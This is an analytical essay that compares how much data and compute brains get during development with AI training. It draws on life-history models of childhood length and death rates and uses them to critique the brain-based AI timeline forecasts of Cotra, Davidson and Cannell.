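An animal that spends an extra year growing up has an extra year in which to die before it breeds. Carl Shulman explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), why this makes training data far more expensive for evolution than for an AI company. He imagined a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If that means every three months, half of the young are alive after three months and a quarter after six. After 30 months, the share still alive is

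(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Going from three months of learning to 30 therefore leaves 1/512 as many animals alive to use what they learned. (Shulman says 1,024, which is the loss compared with no childhood at all.) An AI developer who trains the same network on ten times the data pays for roughly ten times the computation, but doesn't face a similar risk of losing the network before training ends.

The argument depends heavily on the death rate. An animal with a 5% chance of dying each year has an 88% chance of surviving the same 30 months.

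### The best time to stop

A simple illustration shows how brain size could come into this. Suppose the benefit of T years of learning grows as Tᵇ, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−mT), where m is the death rate. The expected payoff is

Tᵇ × e^(−mT)

Making childhood 1% longer raises the benefit by about b% and lowers survival by about mT%. The payoff is highest when the two are equal, so the best length is

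T = b/m

No species follows this exactly. The formula assumes a constant death rate, leaves out the body's growth and gives no advantage to breeding early.

For Shulman's small mammal, m is about 2.8 per year. If b is 1, doubling the time spent learning doubles the value of what is learned, and the best childhood lasts about four months. For 30 months to be best, b would have to be about 7, which means that doubling the time would multiply that value by more than 100.

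Brain size doesn't appear in the formula. If a larger brain made everything an animal learned twice as valuable, the benefit would double for short and long childhoods alike, and the best T would stay the same. A larger brain lengthens childhood only if it raises b or comes with a lower m.

A larger brain would raise b if small brains soon ran out of things they could learn while large ones kept improving. Animals with larger brains could also have a lower death rate, either because they are clever enough to avoid predators or because they tend to have large bodies, which few predators attack. If the death rate falls as N^(−c), where N is brain size, the best length of childhood grows as Nᶜ. The data exponent is then c, even if larger brains have no special need for data.

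### Chimpanzees and foragers

The anthropologists Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, compiled survival figures for four hunter-gatherer groups and for wild chimpanzees at five sites. Treating deaths before age 15 as if they came at a constant rate gives a rough check on the illustration:

| | Survive to 15 | Death rate per year | Best childhood if b = 1 | Actual age at first reproduction |
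|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 35% | 0.070 | 14 years | 14.3 years |
| Hunter-gatherers | 60% | 0.034 | 29 years | 19.7 years |

The match for chimpanzees is mostly luck. Survival to age 15 ranged from 9% for males at one site to about 80% for females at another, and at those rates the best length of childhood would be 6 and 69 years respectively. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues also warn that recent epidemics may have made the pooled death rate too high.

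Comparing the two species is more informative. If b were the same for both, the lower human death rate would make childhood twice as long in humans as in chimpanzees, but it is only about 1.4 times as long. So we can explain the long human childhood without assuming that the benefits of learning rise more steeply for humans than for chimpanzees. We don't need that assumption for the gap between small mammals and people either, because Shulman's mammal has a death rate about 80 times that of the foragers, while people take only 52 times as long as rats to mature.

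Human childhood may be shorter than the illustration predicts because women can't postpone having children indefinitely. Forager women have their last child at 39 on average, so if they started at 29 they would lose about half of their childbearing years. People also keep learning after they start having children. *The emergence of humans* (Kaplan and Robson, 2002) reports that women among the Hiwi, a foraging people of South America, don't gather roots at their best rate until they are 35 to 45.

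This way of life needs a low death rate. Foragers eat more than they produce until they are about 20. By age 15, they have consumed 22% of their expected lifetime calorie consumption and produced 4% of their expected lifetime calorie production, compared with 43% and 40% for chimpanzees. At about 45, foragers produce a surplus of around 1,750 calories a day, seven times the highest surplus of a female chimpanzee. But fewer than one chimpanzee in ten reaches 40. When Kaplan and Robson combined human food production with chimpanzee survival rates, the average individual ate more over a lifetime than it produced.

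Kaplan and Robson also built a mathematical model in which an animal uses energy to build its brain at the start of life, later uses that brain to get food, and uses some of the food to stay alive. If learning becomes more important, so that the animal produces less food when young and more when older, selection favours a larger brain and putting more food towards survival. A drop in deaths from outside causes has the same effect, though they say it is then less clear what keeps the population from growing.

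Large brains and long lives can evolve together because each makes the other more beneficial. The model is less informative about childhood because it assumes how productivity changes with age, and the age at which learning stops can't evolve in it.

### Parents pay for the brain

Growing up slowly takes energy as well as adding to the risk of death. An adult human brain uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy at rest, and a young animal's brain can take more than half, according to *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022). The brain's share is largest before the animal has learned to find food.

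Van Schaik, Song and colleagues, in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), call this the bootstrapping problem. They argue that parents solve it by providing for their young through eggs, pregnancy, milk, food and warmth. Some of the best evidence comes from birds. Chicks that find their own food hatch with more developed brains than chicks fed by their parents, but have smaller brains for their size as adults. Across 1,176 bird species, longer parental provisioning is associated with larger adult brains. In mammals, brain size is more closely linked to help from fathers than to help from other helpers, perhaps because fathers are more reliable.

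These are correlations, and larger-brained parents may just be better at feeding their young. Even if provisioning does make larger brains possible, it doesn't necessarily lengthen the juvenile period or give those brains more time to learn. Suppose a mother keeps all her young alive until they stop nursing at age one, after which they face the usual death rate m. More of them survive, but each survivor faces the same trade-off as before between learning more and risking death. The best length of childhood is therefore still b/m, as long as that is more than a year.

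In the illustration, childhood can lengthen only if protection continues after weaning, as it does in humans. Forager children stop nursing at about two and a half but depend on others for food into their late teens. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues argue that sharing food lowers these children's death rate by helping sick children recover and letting the young spend less time foraging. They say there is suggestive evidence that the human way of getting food lowers death rates, and strong evidence for other parts of their theory.

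Unpublished work by van Schaik and colleagues bears on whether longer childhoods come from lower death rates or from a greater benefit of learning. In 18 primate species, those with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive until they first bred, although they took longer to reach that age. If one species takes twice as long as another to mature and more of its young survive, its average death rate must be less than half as high. In the illustration, the best childhood has mT = b, so better survival to maturity means a lower b. This suggests that long primate childhoods come mainly from lower death rates, not from benefits of learning that rise more steeply. The sample is small, however, and brain size relative to the body is a poor stand-in for the number of synapses.

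Where parental care and intelligence can't reduce deaths much, large brains may not evolve. Heldstab and colleagues note that a longer adult life may not make up for the later and less frequent breeding of larger-brained animals. They suggest that heavy predation keeps brains small in many small-bodied lineages, which is close to Shulman's argument.

The long human childhood may have evolved for reasons other than learning. Bogin and Smith (2000), in *Evolution of the Human Life Cycle*, argue that childhood and adolescence evolved because they increase parents' fertility and reduce mortality. Forager mothers, who get help feeding their children, give birth about 41 months apart, compared with 67 months for chimpanzees. If Bogin and Smith are right, the extra hours of experience are a by-product of a way to raise more children.

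The idea that young animals simply need time to grow also has a formal version. *A model for brain life history evolution* calculates how much of its growth energy a body should give to the brain at each age. Even when individuals only have to get food from their environment, possibly with their mothers' help, the model produces a childhood, an adolescence, and a brain the size of an ancient human's. But it uses values estimated from modern humans, which makes the human-like result less surprising.

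### Helpless infants and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016) argue in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* that large brains both make infants need more care and help parents provide it. A baby with a large head has to be born early to fit through the birth canal, which makes it more helpless. It then needs cleverer parents, who have larger brains and therefore babies with larger heads.

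Their model gives a child's chance of surviving from birth to maturity as

e^(−Mγ/I)

where M is the time to maturity, I is the parents' intelligence and γ sets the overall level of danger. This is the same as e^(−mT) with a death rate of γ/I, so doubling the parents' intelligence halves the death rate. If natural selection then set the length of childhood by T = b/m, childhood would lengthen in proportion to parental intelligence. Larger brains would get more data because they kept children safer. (That last step isn't part of the model, in which a child matures when its head reaches 99% of its adult size.)

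Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 for 100 generations. Those that began with large enough brains and early enough births evolved even larger brains and earlier births, while others moved towards smaller brains and later births. The feedback can therefore sustain the evolution of larger brains, but something else has to start it. Piantadosi and Kidd say that the results are sensitive to the model's settings and that the theory should be treated as tentative.

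They also tested whether infant helplessness is linked to intelligence in 23 primate genera, using age at weaning as a measure of helplessness. Genera that wean later did better on tests of intelligence. Once the analysis included weaning age, adding brain volume barely improved predictions of test performance.

Weaning age could stand for several things, including helplessness, nutrition and time spent with a mother, so this result doesn't clearly show that time to learn matters more than brain size. Weaning age is an odd measure of helplessness because chimpanzees wean later than people, which would make a newborn chimpanzee count as more helpless than a newborn human. The analysis didn't include humans.

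### Sixty-three million years or six

If an animal can spare so little time to learn, its brain may get less experience than it could use. The Chinchilla law links the best amount of training data to a network's size. Shulman told Patel that, under this law, a human-sized brain would get "many millions of years of education". He concluded that animals are systematically undertrained compared with how people would train an AI system. Even so, he thinks brains learn more efficiently than today's networks.

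At 20 data points per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses needs

20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ data points

At one data point a second, day and night, that takes about 63 million years. At 10⁷ a second, the usual estimate in bits for the optic nerve, it takes about six years. With the rates from earlier sections, the time needed is:

| What counts as a data point | Per second | With 10¹⁴ synapses | With 10¹⁵ synapses |
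|---|---|---|---|
| One moment of experience | 1 | 63 million years | 630 million years |
| A pass, at the speed of simple reactions | 5 | 13 million years | 130 million years |
| A bit of deliberate behaviour | 10 | 6 million years | 63 million years |
| A bit entering the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 6,300 years | 63,000 years |
| A bit in the optic nerve | 10⁷ | 6 years | 63 years |

An 18-year-old with 10¹⁴ synapses has had enough data if each waking second supplies more than about five million data points, and too little otherwise. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a data point.

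The figure of 20 is a number of *tokens* per parameter, so it should change when the unit does. A token carries at most about 16 bits, so 20 tokens carry up to 320 bits. At 320 bits per synapse, the optic nerve would need about 100 years to deliver enough data, rather than six. Converting to passes shortens the time instead. If one pass takes in 1,000 tokens, as in the language models of a few years ago, 20 tokens are a fiftieth of a pass, and a brain making five passes a second would need about 13,000 years.

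People discussing the claim online have pointed out that applying the law to a person requires knowing how many parameters a brain is equivalent to and how many tokens a lifetime is equivalent to. We don't know either number to within a factor of ten. For example, the visual field could count as one snapshot a second or as 30, and the law gives no way to choose between them.

We can more easily say which of two brains is more undertrained, because the unit of data cancels out if both take in data at the same rate. A person has about 76 times as many waking hours before maturity as a rat but 430 times as many neurons, so a person gets less than a fifth as many hours per neuron. By the age of first birth, a person has had about half as many hours per neuron as a chimpanzee. If brains need data in proportion to their size, people either fall further short of what they need than rats and chimpanzees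 do, or have less to spare.

### The price of time and the price of size

There is reason to expect some undertraining in brains, however we measure experience, because doubling the length of childhood probably burdens an animal more than doubling the size of its brain. For an engineer, by contrast, doubling the training data adds as much compute as doubling the size of the network.

At the death rate in the table of foragers and chimpanzees, about half of forager children live to 19.7, the usual age of first reproduction. If childhood were twice as long, only about a quarter would survive it, and a woman would have her first child at the age when she now has her last. Shulman estimates that doubling the brain would raise its energy use from 20% to 40% of the body's present total. The extra energy would be hard to supply, especially in a famine, and harder still for an infant, whose brain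 takes about 65% of its resting energy in the first year. But doubling the brain, unlike doubling childhood, wouldn't use up almost all of a woman's childbearing years.

Since larger brains also tend to slow development, some of the cost of extra time comes with the extra size.

Even a modest difference in price could have a large effect on the best amount of data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks slowly, as D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of data. Suppose 1% more data costs an animal k times as much as 1% more synapses. For a brain of a given size, the best amount of data is then lower than an engineer's by a factor of

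k^(1/0.28) ≈ k^3.6

If added time burdens an animal twice as much as added size, the best amount of data is about 12 times smaller. If that ratio, k, is about 70, an animal would do best with 18 years of data, where the engineer's rule calls for 63 million. Nobody has measured k, and the formula may not apply to brains, but the calculation shows that a brain could be severely undertrained by an engineer's standard even when its childhood is the best length for the animal.

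"Undertrained" here means that the same computation would achieve more with a smaller brain and a longer education. It doesn't mean that a brain has more synapses than it can use. Shulman himself estimates that doubling the size of the human brain would raise cognitive ability by about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. He extrapolates from the modest correlation between brain size and test scores, far beyond the range of actual human brains, so the figure is very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, people have enough experience to benefit from more synapses.

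The law may not hold for brains. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would be over 6,000 times larger than the largest one used to fit the law, and at that size Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives about 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Brains also start with inherited expectations and may use a better learning algorithm. If a brain's error due to limited data were half a language model's at every amount of data, the brain would need about a twelfth as much data to bring that error down to the same level.

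Skills that take decades to master provide evidence that doesn't depend on converting experience into tokens. Kaplan and Robson report that forager men bring home four times as many calories per hour of hunting at 35 as at 20, although their brains stopped growing long before. Their total waking experience grows by only three quarters over those years, but their hunting experience grows by much more. A well-trained network would also keep improving with extra practice. The hunters' improvement therefore shows that a full-sized brain can still gain a lot from more data at 20, but not that it has had less than the best amount for its size.

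## How the choice of measure changes comparisons of brain and AI compute

An engineer who makes a network larger usually gives it more data as well. Evolution seems to have been more sparing, and the difference feeds directly into estimates of how much computation trained a brain. If data grows as Nᵃ, learning compute grows as N¹⁺ᵃ. The table shows how many times more learning compute the larger of two brains gets:

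| Size ratio | a = 0 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.67 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (chimpanzee to human) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 47 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 430 (rat to human, in neurons) | 430 | 2,700 | 8,900 | 25,000 | 185,000 |
| 1,500 (rat to human, in synapses) | 1,500 | 13,000 | 58,000 | 200,000 | 2.3 million |

The exponent was 0.67 across rats, macaques, chimpanzees and humans, and about 0.3 for humans and chimpanzees alone. Comparing two real animals doesn't require an exponent. Humans have 430 times as many neurons as rats and take 52 times as long to mature, and multiplying the two gives about 22,000 times as much learning compute. The exponent matters when there is no second animal to measure, as when comparing a human with an artificial network or with a hypothetical person whose brain is ten times the normal size.

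In this formula, a brain's data has to be measured in time, because every second adds the same amount to lifetime compute. A larger brain that got richer data per hour might learn more from the same computation, but the formula wouldn't show it.

### Davidson's two methods

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how much more training strong AI would need than weak AI. Weak AI here means AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, and strong AI means AI that could do practically all of them. He measured the difference in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, and called this difference the effective FLOP gap.

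Nobody can measure this gap in advance, so he looks for clues in his full report, some of them from comparing pairs of brains. He estimates the difference in compute within each pair in two ways. The first takes the difference in brain size and assumes that an engineer would increase the data in proportion, following Hoffmann and colleagues' rule (a = 1). The second uses the time the animals actually spend learning.

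| Pair | Data grows with size | Actual learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Rat to human | 1,000,000 times | 30,000 times |
| Chimpanzee to human | 100 times | 10 times |
| Human to a human with ten times the brain | 100 times | 10 times |

He starts with a human brain three orders of magnitude larger than a rat's. If data grows in proportion to brain size, it adds another three, so compute increases by six orders of magnitude. The second method uses the length of childhood instead, which is about 1.5 orders of magnitude longer in humans than in rats, so compute increases by 4.5.

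The human comparison depends on a long extrapolation. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain ten times larger and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. He guessed that this range would cover the gap between weak and strong AI. Training a network ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute if its data grows too. But a person with a larger brain doesn't get a longer life to learn from, so the second method gives only a tenfold increase in compute.

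The largest review of brain volume and test scores implies a gain of 3.6 points for each 10% increase in volume. At that rate, the brain would have to be 18 times larger to gain the same 110 points, and the two answers would be about 18 and 340. No studies cover anything close to a tenfold difference in brain volume between healthy people, so the choice between 4.5 and 3.6 points matters less than the uncertainty from extrapolating that far.

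### The part that isn't brain size

Davidson's three orders of magnitude between rat and human consist of two for the difference in synapses and one for better "software", meaning that a human brain may also make better use of its synapses. Human childhood is 1.5 orders of magnitude longer, so the data exponent is 0.5 if we divide by all three orders and 0.75 if we divide only by the two that measure size.

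Leaving software out changes the comparison between the methods more than it changes the exponent:

| Pair, without software | Data grows with size | Actual learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Rat to human | 10,000 times | 3,000 times |
| Chimpanzee to human | 9 times | 3 times |

The two methods now differ by a factor of three for the rat, down from a factor of 30. Most of the earlier gap arose because the first method counts the extra order of magnitude for software twice, once as size and once as data.

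Counting software twice may be justified if better software makes a brain perform like one ten times larger, because an engineer without that software would have to build the larger network and then supply the data to train it. But if better software only helps a brain learn faster, it should count once, and the first method's answer for the rat should be 100,000. Davidson has a sound reason to include software, since he wants to know how much AI training would make up the whole difference between the animals. But software has to be left out when the question is whether larger brains get more data.

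His estimate of two orders of magnitude for the difference in size is also low. The larger brain has 430 times as many neurons, so a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude in length of childhood gives an exponent of 0.57. Using the 52-fold difference in age at maturity instead raises the exponent to 0.65.

### From brains to weak and strong AI

Comparing animals with AI requires a guess about which animal corresponds to weak AI. Davidson thought it "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, but he found the chimpanzee more plausible. His best guess from the two animals was a gap of about three orders of magnitude, though he thought one order was possible. He estimated two to three orders from human brain size and about five from AI systems themselves. On a scale of one to five, he gave the animal evidence a weight of two and the brain size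 evidence a weight of three. He gave the AI evidence a weight of three for progress within one kind of task and four for comparisons between different kinds.

AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft II*, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had 117 million parameters and took 10¹⁹ FLOP, so two networks of nearly the same size differed 20,000-fold in training compute. Davidson attributes this to several things, including noisier data and the longer wait in a game before a player learns whether a move was good. The choice of exponent changes the comparison between a chimpanzee and a human by a smaller factor than this.

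Overall, Davidson estimated a gap of four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. In his simplest calculation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so weak AI would become strong AI in eight years. At that rate, a factor of 10 for the chimpanzee corresponds to two years, and a factor of 100 to four. His full model also includes AI speeding up the research, and its median for the same transition is about three years.

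He acknowledges that comparisons within one species or between two similar ones probably make the gap look too small, because they ignore how much better AI is at some tasks than at others. He also acknowledges that using actual learning time assumes extra computation helps an AI as much as it helped our ancestors. It might help an AI less, because brains may have a better learning algorithm, or more, because engineers, unlike apes, can choose the amount of data. The published summary lists data and training environments among the inputs that the model leaves out. The model's main variable is compute, so it can't represent a world with plenty of chips and nothing left to train on.

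### A reviewer's table of hidden toys

The most direct challenge to this use of brains is in an unsigned review of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer wanted Davidson to explain what training data means for a brain and why larger-brained animals would have more of it. Between species, the reviewer thought there was "surprisingly good evidence" that they do, and offered the age at which young animals reach a certain stage of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight:

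| Species | Cortical neurons | Age | Weeks per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Monkey | 500 million to 3 billion | 1 to 2 months | 6 |
| Great ape | 7.5 to 9 billion | 5 months | 2.5 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months | 2 |

The age at which the skill appears grows more slowly than the number of cortical neurons, since the last column of the table falls from 8 to 2. Between cat and human, the age grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power of 0.7. The reviewer instead reads the growth as roughly proportional, at about two weeks per billion neurons. The exponent of 0.7 is close to the slope for age at maturity, although the table covers a skill that appears in infancy.

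The age at which an animal starts looking for hidden objects may not measure learning. Larger brains take longer to develop, and a baby may start looking for a hidden toy at eight months because the circuits for it have only just formed. Age is also counted from birth, when a kitten's brain is much less developed than a monkey's.

The reviewer knew of no evidence that larger brains within a species get more data, and said that Davidson should therefore halve the two orders of magnitude he got from a human brain ten times larger. Davidson had raised the same possibility.

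The reviewer's other objection was that comparing brains gives a lower limit on the gap, because two brains have similar strengths and weaknesses while AI's abilities are uneven. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then it is at least four. Averaging them gives three, which is too low, and the reviewer thought Davidson's weighting came close to averaging. If the reviewer is right, the larger lower limits from AI systems would determine the estimate, and whether a chimpanzee's childhood counts for 10 or 100 would hardly affect the forecast.

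### Cannell's model

Jacob Cannell puts far more weight on brains. In a forecast from 2022, he proposed that the capability of a good learning system is roughly proportional to

P = C × T

where C is its operations per second and T is the time it spends learning. For a cat, he multiplies 1.2 × 10¹² synapses by 100 signals a second and by the 2 × 10⁷ seconds (about eight months) that a cat takes to mature, which gives about 2 × 10²¹ operations. He also estimates how many bits each system can store and how many bits of data it receives:

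| System | Operations | Capacity in bits | Data in bits | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 100 |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 1 |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹³ | 5 |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 |

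Data doesn't appear in the formula for P. Cannell assumes that successful systems get data roughly in proportion to their capacity, so compute can stand for both. He thinks the table supports this, but it does so only loosely. Capacity grows by ten orders of magnitude from the nematode to the human, while data grows by eight. Across the six animals, a fitted line has data (in bits) growing as about the 0.74 power of capacity.

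Much of that comes from his assumptions. He assumes that cats and ravens take in visual data at a tenth of the human rate, without measurements of either. He also counts a cat's learning time only until maturity but a person's until about age 30, which makes the human learning time 50 times as long as the cat's. Counting a person's only until age 13 would make it 20 times as long and, if data is measured by time, would lower the exponent between the two species from 0.76 to 0.59.

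The long-finned pilot whale is an awkward case because its P could be about 1.6 times ours. It has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a person and matures in perhaps two thirds of the time. Cannell answers that the open sea is a poor place to learn, with few chances to use tools, and that whales lack the accumulated knowledge that he thinks makes human data so valuable. Both answers are reasonable, but they concern the content of the data, which P does not measure.

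One entry in his full table unintentionally illustrates the same point. Computers mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum did about 5 × 10²⁸ operations between 2018 and 2022, about 5,000 times his figure for a person, but learned nothing because they had no parameters to adjust and no data to train on.

Critics mostly attacked the ranking of capabilities. Cannell ranked VPT, an OpenAI system that plays *Minecraft*, above a cat, and at first wrote that it played as well as trained people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who helped run a *Minecraft* competition, called this wildly false, and Cannell narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools. Shah also argued that simulated worlds vary much less than the real one, so succeeding in them takes less learning. Cannell replied that many house cats see little beyond the inside of one house. Neither had a measure of variety, and without one it is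 hard to say how many hours of *Minecraft* are equivalent to an hour of a cat's experience.

Another reader pointed out that Google's PaLM had more training compute than GPT-3 but still seemed far below human level. Cannell replied that he predicts only a correlation across many systems, and that each system needs a suitable design and training. A correlation that loose is easy to believe, but it gives much less support to his forecast of a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032, which needs the relation to hold at one particular point.

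### The bee in the maze

Cotra had defended her use of brain comparisons partly by saying that vision models were about as capable as bees and used similar amounts of computation. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted on LessWrong as guicost, checked this using a task that researchers had given to both bees and vision models.

In a maze experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004), bees saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The correct picture was identical to the sample during training, but in the test it was a different picture of the same kind, such as another landscape or plant stem. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From this, Shor estimated they would score about 55% with five pictures to choose from. An image model by Lee and colleagues (2019) scored 72.8% with five choices, on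 similarly blurry images and with one example of each category.

For the bee's compute, Shor applied Carlsmith's method to a million neurons and a billion synapses, and counted only the third of the brain that handles vision and learning. That part does about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. If a choice takes five seconds (an admitted guess), then

4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image, a thousand times less.

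This figure covers only the compute each used to apply what it had learned, so it can't show whether the network needed less training compute than the bee. One reader raised this point because most of the computation in AI development goes on training. By Shor's figures, a whole bee brain does about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so it would do roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP over the million seconds that Cannell assumes a bee takes to grow up. Training takes about three times as much compute per image as prediction does, so the same total would let the network process some 200 million images in training. If it processed fewer than that, it used less compute than the bee in training as well as in prediction.

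The bees do better than the network when the measure is data. They made about 80 rewarded visits to the maze over three days, and Shor judged that they needed orders of magnitude fewer examples of such tasks than the network did. But a bee starts the task with a nervous system that evolution has shaped for telling flowers apart, and with whatever it has already seen on its flights.

Shor also suggested that a bee's learning during its life may resemble how GPT-3 picks up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. If so, evolution would be the counterpart of training, and a bee's life would hardly count as training data. But the comparison is imperfect, because a bee's synapses do change when it learns.

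Shah thought the comparison was unfair to the bee, because bees do many things besides the one task the network performs. A bee may also know the right answer but choose to go elsewhere. He would have reduced the factor from 1,000 to about 20. Shor agreed that the test favoured the network. Using the factor directly in Cotra's model moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

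### Past the lifetime figure

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. This is 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra gave for a human lifetime, and five times the top of the range that follows from Carlsmith's estimates. Newer models may well have used more.

How impressive that is depends on which of Cotra's readings of "the brain's training" one has in mind:

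| What counts as the brain's training | FLOP | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| One lifetime, adjusted upwards by Cotra | 10²⁷ | 0.5 |
| A brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 |
| A brain-sized network, slower feedback | 10³³ | 1/2 million |
| A brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁶ | 1/2 billion |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1/200 trillion |

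The estimates in the three middle rows start from a network about as large as a brain and use a scaling law to estimate how much data it needs. They differ in what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to determine whether a change to the network's parameters helped. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be a year, or 30 million seconds, for running a company. The definition of one data point changes the answer by six orders of magnitude, more than the whole range of exponents does between a rat and a human.

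(These are amounts for 2020's algorithms. Better algorithms since then make each of Grok 4's operations worth more, so it stands higher against the lower rows than the last column suggests.)

Training runs have passed the lifetime figure, so if training a mind takes about as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, a shortage of computation is no longer the obstacle. PaLM used 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and nothing like an industrial revolution followed, which is evidence against the idea that this much is enough with any reasonable method. Byrnes's version could still be true, because it assumes an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

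The same total compute can come from a large network trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot, so a 500-fold difference in compute doesn't show that Grok 4 has had 500 times a person's education. Suppose all 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had gone on a single run over text, at 20 tokens per parameter. The network would have about 2 × 10¹² parameters and 4 × 10¹³ tokens of training text. A person has at least 50 times as many synapses as the network has parameters but, by the age of 12, has met perhaps 400,000 times fewer words.

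It also doesn't show that people learn 500 times more efficiently, because the uncertainty about the brain's speed alone spans a factor of 10,000. And a language model learns from the written work of many thousands of professions, which no person is asked to do.

### Biological anchors in hindsight

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050 in her 2020 report, and within a few years she had moved it to 2040. Davidson's model uses the same estimates of the training required and has a median of 2043. The dates moved for several reasons, including faster growth in spending and the prospect of AI helping with AI research, but new evidence about brains doesn't seem to have been one of them.

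Some later criticism concerns how the estimates use a brain's size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that networks should get more data than developers had been giving them, which made it possible to train a better network for the same money. Yet the finding made the estimates from Cotra's method more pessimistic, because the method fixes the network at the size of a brain and then uses a scaling law to set the amount of data. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 10²⁹ FLOP at GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, and twelve times as much at 20 tokens per parameter. An engineer who learned the new rule would build a smaller network instead.

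The alternative is to estimate the brain's data directly, as with its synapses, and accept that brains may not have the best ratio of data to synapses. That means using the lifetime figure again, which depends on what counts as data.

Cannell objected instead that the method would have failed on a past case. He argued that applying it to a monkey's visual system would have implied that AI was nowhere near monkey-level vision in 2022, when in his opinion AI had already reached it. One defender of the method replied that this would be strong evidence if somebody worked it out in full, but doubted that AI had matched bees or ravens.

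Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute needed for human-level AI without using the brain. It extrapolates a scaling law for neural networks, then compares the result with how much compute developers will be able to afford each year. The unit of data is obvious because engineers chose it. But the estimate depends entirely on the extrapolation, and there is no second kind of learner to check it against.

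The lifetime figure is still useful as a benchmark for how far algorithms could improve. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses it this way in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which considers an AI that can automate AI research and took 10²⁸ FLOP to train. The paper estimates that training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning, going from 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP. With further gains beyond human learning, for instance from better data, it estimates a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, though Forethought admits to a fair amount of guesswork. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates about 12 orders of magnitude for software.

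The first four orders of magnitude depend on what counts as human learning. Given Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, they could be anywhere from two to six. They also leave out inherited expectations. If these greatly reduce the data a child needs, a network that starts from random parameters would need a better algorithm than the brain's to learn as much with 10²⁴ FLOP as a person does.
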